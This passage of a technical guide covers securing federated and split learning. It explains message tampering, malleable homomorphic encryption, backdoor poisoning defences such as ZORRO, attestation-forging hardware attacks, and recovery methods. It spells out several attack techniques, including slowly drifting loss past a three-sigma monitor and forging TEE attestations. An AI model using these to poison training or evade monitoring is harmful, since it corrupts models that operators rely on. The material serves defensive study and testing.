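The shape matters because the bytes for the numbers 1 to 6 could be read as two records, (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), or as three, (1, 2), (3, 4) and (5, 6). In U-shaped split learning, the server sends both activations and gradients, so it should also sign the message type. Otherwise, a relay could swap activations and gradients of the same shape.

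A step number stops replay only if the receiver remembers which numbers it has already accepted. Signing the model version too is useful when an operator restores an earlier copy of the model and training reaches step 500 a second time. If the signature covered only the step number, a relay could replay a message from the first step 500.

Signatures add little traffic, but the server can't check one until it has received the whole message, and it shouldn't train on any part of the message before that check.

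Signatures can't directly protect the output of an aggregator. If an aggregator averages 100 signed updates, the average is a new set of numbers that no client has signed. The main server could check it by asking for all 100 originals, but then the aggregator would no longer save any traffic.

### Calculating with encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption lets a machine calculate with numbers it can't read. *BlindFL* (Gronberg, Saebo and colleagues, 2025) uses it for federated learning. Clients encrypt parts of their models with a public key, the server averages the encrypted weights, and the clients decrypt the result. A separate machine creates new keys for every round and releases the private key only after all clients have sent their weights. This makes it harder for one client to read another's weights in transit.

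The server can calculate with the encrypted weights because it has the public key, but anyone else with that key can do the same. Paillier encryption, a well-known scheme for adding encrypted numbers, makes this easy to see. In a toy version, the public key is 15. To encrypt 5, the client picks a random number, say 2, and computes

(1 + 15 × 5) × 2¹⁵ = 76 × 32,768

It divides the result by 15², or 225, and sends the remainder, 68.

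An attacker who knows the public key multiplies 68 by 1 + 15 × 3 = 46 and again keeps the remainder after division by 225, which is 203. The holder of the private key decrypts 203 as follows:

1. Raise it to the power of 4 and take the remainder after division by 225, which gives 31.
2. Subtract 1 and divide by 15, which gives 2.
3. Multiply by 4 and take the remainder after division by 15, which gives 8.

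The attacker has added 3 to an encrypted 5 without decrypting it. (Anyone could break this toy key by factoring 15, but real keys are far too large to factor.) The attacker could also flip the sign of an encrypted number, or encrypt a different number and send that instead.

Paillier encryption has to allow such changes, because a scheme that prevented them would also prevent the server from adding the numbers. PPFPL, which calculates with encrypted prototypes, therefore needs separate protection for its messages too.

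The example above shows that homomorphic encryption alone doesn't protect integrity, although Kokaj and Mollakuqe (2025), in *Mathematical Proposal for Securing Split Learning Using Homomorphic Encryption and Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, hypothesise that it "ensures mathematical integrity" in split learning. Their proposed system also has each client prove that it computed its activations correctly. If the proof refers to the exact encrypted message, the server can detect a later change. But the proof doesn't show that the client's data was unpoisoned, because a client can correctly compute the activation of a poisoned photo too.

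### Changing one message in a masked sum

Secure aggregation hides each client's update with random masks that cancel when the server adds the masked updates. Suppose clients A, B and C want to send 5, 7 and 9. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret number, which one adds to its value and the other subtracts from its own. All results wrap around at 100, as in the earlier example with the secret number 47.

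| Client | Value | Shared with A | Shared with B | Shared with C | Message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | – | +30 | +12 | 47 |
| B | 7 | −30 | – | +44 | 21 |
| C | 9 | −12 | −44 | – | 53 |

The messages add up to 121, which wraps around to 21, the sum of 5, 7 and 9. The server learns the sum but none of the three values.

If an attacker changes B's message from 21 to 51, the sum becomes 51 and the average rises from 7 to 17. The attacker can do this without knowing B's value or any mask. The server can't detect the change because every masked message looks like a random number between 0 and 99. For the same reason, it can't use a median or a trimmed mean on the individual updates. Kokaj and Mollakuqe note that secure aggregation is vulnerable to dishonest clients that send manipulated updates, and an outsider's changes enter the sum in the same way.

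Replaying an old message would do more obvious damage. If clients choose new masks each round, the masks in the old message don't cancel and the sum becomes a random number.

### Remedies for encrypted and masked messages

The remedy with the least overhead is to send the encrypted or masked message over an authenticated connection, or to sign it if it passes through a relay. An outsider can still compute on the ciphertext, but the receiver rejects the result. This adds only a few bytes to each TLS record or one signature to each message. It doesn't protect against the machine that sums the messages, which must be able to change the numbers to add them.

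Homomorphic authentication tags do protect against that machine, because it can add the tags as well as the values. In a simple version, the clients and the main server share a secret number, say 7, and each client also shares a fresh secret with the server for every message. The tag is

7 × value + fresh secret

with results wrapping around at 101. If two clients send 5 and 7 with fresh secrets of 20 and 33, their tags are 55 and 82. The aggregator forwards the sum of the values, 12, and the sum of the tags, 137, which wraps around to 36. The server computes 7 × 12 + 20 + 33 = 137, gets 36 as well and accepts the sum. If the aggregator changes the 12 to 15, the correct tag is 57. To find it, the aggregator would need to know the secret 7.

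One tag can cover a long list of values if the shared secret has a separate number for each position, so the extra traffic is small. The main difficulty is managing the secrets. The server needs an exact list of the clients in each sum, and a single dishonest client could give the shared secret to the aggregator. These tags work only for sums and weighted sums, so an aggregator that took a median would need a more complicated scheme.

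Neither remedy stops a client from sending a harmful value with a valid tag. To limit the harm, a client can attach a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the server that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, the client might prove that every hidden weight lies between −1 and 1. With 100 clients, one dishonest client could then move the average of any weight by at most 2/100, or 0.02. *ZORRO* (Sheybani, Rieger and colleagues, 2025) mentions RoFL, EIFFeL and zPROBE as systems that use such proofs in federated learning.

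These proofs take much more computation than a signature, and they don't limit the harm that values within the allowed range can do. They also don't replace authentication, because an outsider with the public key could encrypt a different value in the allowed range, produce a valid proof for it and send both in the client's name.

### ZORRO: proving that a client checked its model

Range proofs for federated learning don't transfer easily to split learning in which clients train in turn, because the server has no group of updates to combine. ZORRO instead requires each client to check its own part of the model for a backdoor and prove that it ran the check correctly. It assumes dishonest clients and a server that doesn't collude with them.

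ZORRO is for U-shaped split learning in which each client passes its first and last layers to the next. The clients keep a list of three recent versions of these layers and a note of which one looks safest. A client's turn works like this:

1. It receives the list and a proof from the previous client, and hashes of the listed versions from the server. It checks that they match.
2. It trains from the safest version, while the server uses the matching copy of its own layers.
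3. It gives a risk score to the new version and the three old ones.
4. It removes the version with the highest score and marks the one with the lowest score as safest.
5. It proves to both the server and the next client that it did steps 3 and 4 correctly, and then passes on the list.

The client computes the score from the changes that training made to the weights. It arranges these changes in a square table, applies the discrete cosine transform to rewrite the table as a mixture of slow and fast waves, and adds up the sizes of the slow waves. The idea is that a backdoor contradicts what the model has already learned, and undoing that learning produces large slow waves.

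The client divides the oldest version's score by 0.7 and multiplies the newest version's score by 0.7, so that honest training can progress. Suppose the old versions score 10, 9 and 11, from oldest to newest, and the new one scores 12. The adjusted scores are 14.3, 9, 11 and 8.4, so the client removes the oldest version and marks the new one as safest. If the new version has a backdoor and scores 30, its adjusted score is 21 and the client removes it.

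Computing the transform inside a zero-knowledge proof would be very slow. For a million weights, the table has 1,000 rows and columns, and the transform multiplies it by two other tables of that size, which takes about two billion multiplications. In ZORRO, the verifier instead picks a random list of numbers, and the client proves that the claimed result and the correct formula give the same answer when applied to that list. This takes about four million multiplications. If the list consists of random zeros and ones, a wrong result passes at most half the time, so 20 checks would miss it less than once in a million. Sheybani and colleagues found that this method made the step about 100 times faster.

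The table shows their results in per cent, with a fifth of the clients dishonest:

| Dataset | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, ZORRO | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, ZORRO | Accuracy, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93 | 4 | 71 | 73 | 75 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100 | 1 | 85 | 86 | 87 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.3 | 47 | 56 | 57 |
| MNIST | 100 | 37 | 68 | 99 | 99 |

MNIST is an exception to the paper's main claim that ZORRO reduces attack success to less than 6%. The clients removed every poisoned version in all three runs, but one run still had a high attack success rate. Sheybani and colleagues think, plausibly, that the trigger, a white rectangle, caused a clean model to misclassify images, and that the wrong label happened to be the attacker's chosen digit.

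They also tested attackers who tried to evade the score. Disguising the backdoor with noise worked best, but it raised the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 only from 3.2% to 6.2%. The method needs at least one clean version to start from, and most of the experiments began with three rounds of honest training.

The proof takes less than ten seconds for a client with a million weights, but that timing comes from a large server, so a phone would probably take longer. Traffic stays below 200 MB even with ten million weights. The largest client part in the memory tests, with 419,336 weights, needed up to 943 MB of memory.

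ZORRO gives some protection against outsiders, because the server's hashes reveal any change to a model sent from one client to the next. However, an attacker who could also alter the server's messages could replace the hashes. The proof doesn't cover the activations and gradients in step 2. If an outsider alters those, an honest client trains on bad gradients and then correctly proves that it scored the resulting model. The score might reveal the damage, but preventing it would require an authenticated connection.

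### Trusted hardware

An operator can also run the relay or aggregator inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that the processor shields from the computer's owner. The processor encrypts the environment's memory, and the client's TLS connection can end inside the environment. The hospital's load balancer could then decrypt activations without letting the company's staff change them.

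Before sending anything, the client asks the hardware for an attestation. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes this as a signed statement that the environment actually ran the code the customer wanted. The attestation usually contains a hash of the software that the machine started, which the client can compare with the hash of the published averaging program. It doesn't show that the program is free of errors or that the other clients' data is genuine.

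In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed how to forge these reports using a device that costs less than $1,000 (*TEE.fail*, 2026). The device sits between a server's memory module and its slot and reads encrypted memory traffic. On current servers, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so an attacker can recognise repeated values without decrypting them.

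To sign a report, the processor picks a secret random number for each signature and uses parts of it to choose which values to look up in a table. Chuang and colleagues recorded the ciphertext of each table entry and matched later lookups to those entries, which revealed the random number. They could then calculate the Intel signing key from that number and a single finished signature. The machine was up to date and had fully trusted status. With the key, they could sign any report. They also passed Nvidia's attestation for graphics processors by using a report from a different computer, while running the work without protection.

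The Hacker News (2025) reported that TEE.fail came weeks after two other attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, which worked on the older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail was the first to work on DDR5.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) presented a $159 device that drops writes to memory. The processor then reads old data, which still decrypts correctly. This is much like replaying a signed message that has no step number, because the encryption doesn't show whether the data is current. On Intel TDX, which protects virtual machines, the attacker can start a malicious virtual machine and give it the attestation of a legitimate one. In a training system, an aggregator that altered every update could pass as the approved program.

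Both attacks require someone to install a device in the server and control the server's ordinary software. Some attacks don't need physical access. *Mior* (2026) describes one that uses only software to read and change protected memory on AMD servers or forge their attestation reports.

Attackers can also get around attestation without breaking the hardware. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar on TLS connections that include an attestation. The attestation shows which software is running but not which server the client has reached, so an attacker can divert the connection to a compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. Clients should therefore also verify the server's identity.

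Intel and AMD consider physical attacks like TEE.fail outside the scope of their products' protection. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that stopping TEE.fail and Battering RAM requires new memory-encryption hardware, but that guarded data centres make such attacks harder. Chuang and colleagues suggest checking where a machine is or accepting only processors known to be in secure places. An attestation from a large cloud provider's data centre is therefore better evidence than one from a volunteer's computer, whose owner can open the case at any time.

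### Adding signals in the air

Some wireless systems let the radio signals do the adding. In over-the-air aggregation, all devices transmit at the same time on the same frequency, and the server receives the sum of their signals. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview on Over-the-Air Federated Edge Learning*, describe how each device adjusts its signal for the strength of its connection. Suppose three devices want to send 5, 7 and 9, and their signals arrive at 50%, 100% and 25% of their original strength. They amplify them by 2, 1 and 4, so the server receives

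5 + 7 + 9 + noise = 21 + noise

and divides by 3 to get an average of about 7. With 50 devices, this can be up to 50 times as fast as sending the values one after another.

The server never receives an individual message, so it can't check individual tags. Summing the tags in the air wouldn't work either, because ordinary tags require exact values and radio noise changes every sum slightly. An outsider could raise the sum from 21 to 51 without intercepting anything, by transmitting a well-timed signal of 30.

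*Byzantine-Resilient Federated Machine Learning via Over-the-Air Computation* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proposes a defence based on the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. For single numbers, this is the ordinary median. The server finds this point by repeatedly averaging the updates, weighting each by 1 divided by its distance from the current estimate.

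In the earlier example, the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 9, and their plain average is 2. The 9 is 7 away from that average, so it is multiplied by a factor of only 1/7, while 0.4 is 1.6 away and gets a factor of 1/1.6. The next two estimates are 0.77 and 0.40, and later ones move slowly towards the median, 0.3. Each step is a weighted average, so the devices can compute it over the air. The server broadcasts its estimate, each device works out its own factor, and all devices transmit again.

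The repetition can cancel the speed advantage of over-the-air aggregation. Huang, Zhou and colleagues simulated 50 devices and allowed up to 1,000 repetitions for each update of the model. In the time that about 50 repetitions take, the devices could have sent their updates separately.

In the simulation, the devices learned to recognise handwritten digits, and the dishonest ones either changed the labels on their data or sent weights designed to reverse the average. The defence resisted both attacks but performed slightly worse than a version without radio noise. It works only if fewer than half of the devices are dishonest.

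The simulation also had dishonest devices compute their own weights by the rule. A device that instead claimed a much larger weight could pull the estimate towards its update. An outsider who transmitted an extra signal at every repetition wouldn't follow the rule either, so the method has no built-in way to reduce that signal's influence.

Another defence is to divide the devices into groups that transmit at different times or frequencies, so that the server receives one sum per group and can compare them. Yao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Resilient Over-the-Air Federated Learning under Zero-Trust Architecture*, also use each device's past behaviour to choose the groups and decide how much weight to give each device. In their simulations, the model learned almost as well under attack as without one, even with few groups.

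Grouping devices uses more radio time, and one dishonest device can spoil the honest updates in its group. With 50 devices in ten groups of five, the server needs ten transmissions per value instead of one, and rejecting a group discards all five of its updates. The server still can't verify who contributed to each sum unless the devices send separate signed digital messages, which takes all 50 transmissions.

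## Testing the protections and recovering from an altered message

A protection can appear in a system's configuration and still not work on part of a message's route. The surest way to find such gaps is to attack a copy of the system, called a staging environment. The copy should have the same proxies, software versions and settings as the real system, but its own keys and invented data.

### Six tests

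Before each test, the tester should send an ordinary message and confirm that the server trains on it. Otherwise a refusal might only mean that the server is down. The tester then pauses all other traffic, records a hash of the weights on both machines, runs the attack, and hashes the weights again. If either half of the model has changed, the protection has failed, even if an error message appeared.

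| Test | Correct response | Failure in the logs | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present a wrong certificate | The handshake ends with a certificate error | A completed handshake, then a training step | Certificate or name check is off, or client certificates are optional |
| Change one byte on the connection | The receiver reports a bad record and closes the connection | A normal step, but the sender's and receiver's message hashes differ | No TLS on that leg |
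| Change one byte at a relay | The server rejects the signature | The same | Signature is missing or unchecked |
| Resend an old message | The server rejects the step number | Two updates for one client and step | Server does not remember accepted steps |
| Swap two clients' messages | The server rejects both | Two normal steps, each under the wrong client's name | Signature omits the sender, or the server accepts any registered key |
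| Request an unencrypted connection | The server refuses | A session with no TLS version | An insecure option or a forgotten port |

The certificate test needs separate runs with a self-signed certificate, an expired one, one with the wrong server name and one that belonged to a removed client. In TLS 1.3, a client can treat the connection as open before the server has checked the client's certificate. The client's log may therefore show a success followed by an error, so the tester must check the server's log to see whether the server processed anything the client sent.

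The byte test is easy to get wrong because the altered data may never reach TLS. TCP, the protocol that carries TLS, adds a checksum to catch accidental damage. If the tester alters a packet without correcting the checksum, the receiver drops it, the sender transmits the original again and training continues. A small program can avoid this by receiving the data, changing a byte and forwarding it over a second TCP connection, which adds correct checksums.

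A test that alters a message at a relay should make only a tiny change. Flipping the last bit of the 4-byte value 0.5 gives about 0.50000006, a difference no content check would detect. If the server rejects that message, the signature check works.

The replay test should also have a legitimate client send the same step twice over a valid connection, because TLS by itself rejects replayed network traffic. The server should restart between the two sends, since a server that keeps its list of accepted steps only in memory will lose the list and train on the step again.

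For the last test, the tester should try every port, including those behind the load balancer. It also helps to have a client send activations that all contain one unusual number, and then to record the traffic on each leg and search it for that number's bytes. If the bytes appear, that leg is unencrypted.

### Monitoring for what gets through

These tests don't cover a stolen key, a dishonest client or a later change to a setting. A lightweight check covers the last case. Each sender logs a hash of every message it sends, each receiver logs a hash of what arrives, and the operator compares the two lists over a separate, authenticated connection. Any difference reveals an alteration, even on a link without TLS.

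Failed signatures, certificate errors and repeated steps should also trigger an alert. A single failure may be a software fault, but a cluster on one link is a reason to disconnect it. *Zero-Trust Federated Learning for Connected Aftermarket Devices* (Puppala, 2026) describes a system that combines signals such as signature retries, packet loss and the age of a device's last attestation to decide whether to allow a device's request, challenge it or quarantine the device. The system records the evidence behind each decision. It caught 84% of intrusions in a simulation where a fifth of the selected clients were hostile, but the data was entirely synthetic, so this is weak evidence about real networks.

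The model's own loss is another signal, and it can reveal harm from either an outsider or a dishonest participant.

### SecureDrive-FL

*SecureDrive-FL*, published in August 2026, tests loss monitoring as part of a system with an on-path attacker. Six simulated clients on one computer trained an image network to recognise ten driver activities, such as texting or drinking. Over the 120 training rounds, they sent weight updates rather than representations.

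The on-path attacker either listens without changing anything or replaces a client's encrypted update with a false one encrypted with the same public key. In a separate test, two of the six clients try to plant a backdoor.

The system has three defences. Clients add noise during training to limit what an update reveals about any one image. They also encrypt the largest values in each update with homomorphic encryption. The server measures the model's loss on clean validation images after every round and keeps a running mean and standard deviation. If the loss is more than three standard deviations above or below the mean, the server discards the round and returns to the previous weights.

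The table gives final accuracy in per cent:

| Method | No attack | On-path attack | Dishonest clients | Seconds, on-path attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 93.8 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 390 |
| Noise only | 80.0 | 10.4 | 74.0 | 8,806 |
| Selective encryption only | 95.8 | 95.0 | 14.0 | 1,539 |
| SecureDrive-FL | 82.2 | 78.2 | 73.6 | 9,638 |
| Trimmed mean | 94.4 | 95.2 | 91.4 | 373 |
| Krum | 84.4 | 92.8 | 90.2 | 372 |

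The backdoor succeeded on 3.9% of triggered images with SecureDrive-FL and on none with a trimmed mean.

The paper credits encryption for the resistance to the on-path attacker. This is hard to accept, because homomorphic encryption doesn't protect integrity and the attacker in the paper's threat model has the public key. The formula for choosing which values to encrypt adds to the doubt, because with the published settings a weight must change by at least 1.45 in one round to be encrypted. Few weights in an ordinary network change that much, so nearly the whole update would be sent unencrypted.

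A trimmed mean without encryption did better and took one twenty-sixth of the time. The attacker may have altered only a minority of the updates in each round, which a trimmed mean can handle.

The discard rule might explain some of the resistance, but the paper never tests it separately. It is also unclear who would apply the rule. Only the clients hold the decryption key, so the server can't compute the new model and measure its loss. A trusted client would have to do so and report the result, and that report would need protection from alteration.

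### The three-sigma rule and slow attacks

If the losses of honest rounds followed a normal distribution with a fixed mean, 0.27% would lie more than three standard deviations away. The server would discard about 2.7 honest rounds in every 1,000. Over 120 rounds, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.9973¹²⁰ ≈ 28%

Half of these discarded rounds would be unusually good ones. Real losses also fall during training, so a running mean lags behind them, and the server could discard a round because of a sudden, genuine improvement.

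Suppose the mean is 0.50 and the standard deviation 0.02. The server accepts any loss from 0.44 to 0.56, so it would discard a round that raised the loss to 0.70. But an attacker can raise the loss to 0.54, two standard deviations above the mean. If the running mean gives the newest round a weight of 10%, it becomes

0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.54 = 0.504

The attacker can now raise the loss to 0.544, and can raise it further in each later round. Even if the standard deviation stays at 0.02, the mean rises by 0.004 per round. After 50 rounds the mean is 0.70, and the server has accepted every step. In practice the standard deviation would grow too, which would widen the limits.

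*Fast, Private, and Protected* (Assumpcao and Villas, 2025) uses a different rule, which also works with secure aggregation. Clients report the new model's loss on their own data, and the server returns to the last approved checkpoint if the average loss has risen by more than 25%. When one of 12 clients sent noise, the model still reached nearly 80% accuracy, about the same as without an attack, while plain averaging failed.

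A patient attacker can get around this rule even faster, because each approved loss becomes the new reference. Four increases of 20% take the loss from 0.50 to 1.04. The method also lowers the reputation of every client that took part in a discarded round. If an outsider keeps altering one honest client's messages, that client will gradually lose its chance to participate.

A fixed limit on loss would catch both slow attacks. In the three-sigma example, a ceiling of 0.60 would raise an alarm in the 17th round. The operator can lower the ceiling by hand as the model improves. No limit on ordinary loss will catch a backdoor that leaves the loss unchanged.

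### What to record beforehand

Recovery depends on records that the operator can't create afterwards:

- Checkpoints of both halves of the model from the same step, with the optimiser's state and a signed hash.
- The sender, receiver, step, model version and hash of every message, and the result of its signature check.
- The TLS version and certificate used on each connection.
- Every change to keys, proxies and network settings, with its date.
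- The validation loss of each round, and any rounds that the server discarded.

Hashes take little storage. The hospital in the earlier example exchanges four messages per step, so 10,000 steps produce 40,000 hashes of 32 bytes, or 1.28 MB. The messages themselves would fill about 44 GiB, and the activations could reveal patient data to anyone who obtained the archive. *PDLRecover* (2025) raises the same privacy objection to recovery methods that store clients' updates, since a curious server can study the whole history.

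The records should be on a machine where the training servers can add entries but not edit existing ones. An attacker who could rewrite the records could make a poisoned checkpoint look trustworthy.

### Isolating the link and restoring the model

After finding an altered message, the operator should disconnect the affected link and pause training everywhere, because other clients would otherwise keep training with a damaged copy of the server's half of the model. The logs and the poisoned model are evidence, so the operator should copy them before restoring anything.

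The operator next issues new keys to every machine that could have exposed the old ones, including signing keys and any secrets that clients share for masking. The operator must deliver the new keys by a separate route, because an attacker on the old link could intercept or replace them. The operator must also revoke the old keys, and should then repeat the six tests before reconnecting the client.

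The model can then return to the last trusted checkpoint, but that checkpoint may be difficult to find. Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022) point out in *FedRecover* that a server may not know in which round an attack began, so it can't simply choose an earlier model. Message hashes can identify the first alteration. Without them, a safer choice is the last checkpoint from before the link became exposed, for example before someone moved the proxy. In the system by Sheybani and colleagues, clients pass along three recent versions, which would be too few if the attack began before the oldest of them was saved.

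The client and server must restore their halves of the model together. In the earlier toy model, a flipped activation changed the server's weight from 1 to 0.2 and the client's from 2 to 2.4. Restoring only the server's weight gives a prediction of 1 × 2.4 = 2.4, and restoring only the client's gives 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, whereas the correct prediction is 2.

*Split Federated Unlearning* (Chen, Lv and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same problem for clients who want their data removed from a model. It shows that each round influences all later rounds, so undoing only the client's last update generally isn't enough. If every round multiplied a difference by 1.02, the difference would be 2.7 times as large after 50 rounds; at 0.95 per round, it would shrink to 8% of its original size. The paper also shows that updating one half of the model can compensate for errors in the other, but usually not completely.

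### Retraining or rebuilding from history

The simplest way to recover is to retrain from the trusted checkpoint. If an outsider caused the damage, the honest client can take part, because its data didn't cause the problem. Liu and colleagues also describe a split learning design that keeps clients' networks separate, so only the client whose data is being removed has to retrain.

When retraining costs too much, the server may be able to rebuild the model from stored updates. The existing methods are for federated learning with dishonest clients, and they assume that the server has identified those clients. FedRecover starts again from a new model but estimates most of the honest clients' updates instead of asking for them:

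estimated update = stored update + H × (recovered weights − old weights)

H is an estimate of how fast the update changes as the weights change. Suppose a client's stored update was 0.30 when the weight was 2.0. If the recovered weight is 1.5 and H is 0.4, the estimated update is 0.30 + 0.4 × (1.5 − 2.0) = 0.10. Clients compute real updates at the start, at the end and at intervals in between so that errors in the estimates don't build up. In one test with 40 dishonest clients, the method cut a backdoor's success rate from 100% to 1% and saved the clients 88% of the work of retraining.

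FedRecover stores every round. *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) introduced Crab, which stores only the rounds in which the model changed most and the clients that influenced them most. To recover, Crab returns to the most recent stored model that the dishonest clients had not affected much. *FedTrident* (2026) saves even more space by keeping a single running total of each client's updates, which the server can subtract. Subtraction alone leaves some damage, because honest clients also trained from the poisoned models.

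FAUN needs only a recent history of updates. The method, described in *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), averages each dishonest client's last ten updates and uses a small clean dataset to push the average in the most harmful direction. The server subtracts the result from the model for a few rounds while honest clients train, and then training continues normally. The table shows results on MNIST with six dishonest clients out of 20, where the backdoor succeeded 99.8% of the time before recovery.

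| Method | Accuracy, % | Backdoor success, % | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 97.8 | 0.3 | 406 |
| FAUN | 97.3 | 0.5 | 124 |
| Crab | 93.7 | 0.8 | 338 |
| FedRecover | 90.4 | 0.5 | 744 |

Retraining gave the best model and took little more than half as long as FedRecover, which is mainly meant to reduce the clients' work. For a small model, rebuilding from history may not be worthwhile. FAUN was fastest, but it requires the server to keep recent updates from every client, because any of them could turn out to be dishonest. If the attack ended more than ten rounds before it was discovered, the stored updates may contain no trace of it.

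An outsider complicates all of these methods. The server would have to mark individual messages as false, not whole clients, and in split learning it would also have to repair the clients' layers.

### What official guidance asks for

The 2025 edition of the US taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues (NIST, 2025) offers little on interception. It lists six capabilities that an attacker might have, such as control of training data, the model or source code, but does not include control of the network. NIST leaves conventional cyberattacks to other taxonomies. An operator who used only this list could overlook the on-path attacker.

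NIST warns that determined attackers can get around robust averaging. It also says that most backdoors in federated learning fade if the dishonest clients stop taking part regularly, but that those in rarely used weights last longer. Restoring a checkpoint is therefore better than waiting for a backdoor to fade.

On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) announced a draft of the next edition, which focuses on attacks on AI agents. The comment period closes on 18 December.

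The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from US, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies, asks organisations to encrypt data in transit, for example using TLS with AES-256, and to use hashes to detect changes made in transit or storage. It also recommends quantum-resistant signatures and a signed, append-only record of changes. If a training database fails its certificate check, the operator should abort the run and audit the data. The guidance is about datasets, but the same measures suit activations and gradients.

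The agencies' advice on monitoring needs more caution. They suggest that slow changes in a model's performance probably come from natural shifts in the data, while abrupt changes are more likely to come from an attack. An operator following this rule would probably mistake the slow attack on the three-sigma limit for natural drift. If the attacker were on the network, comparing message hashes could distinguish the two, because natural drift does not change a message in transit.
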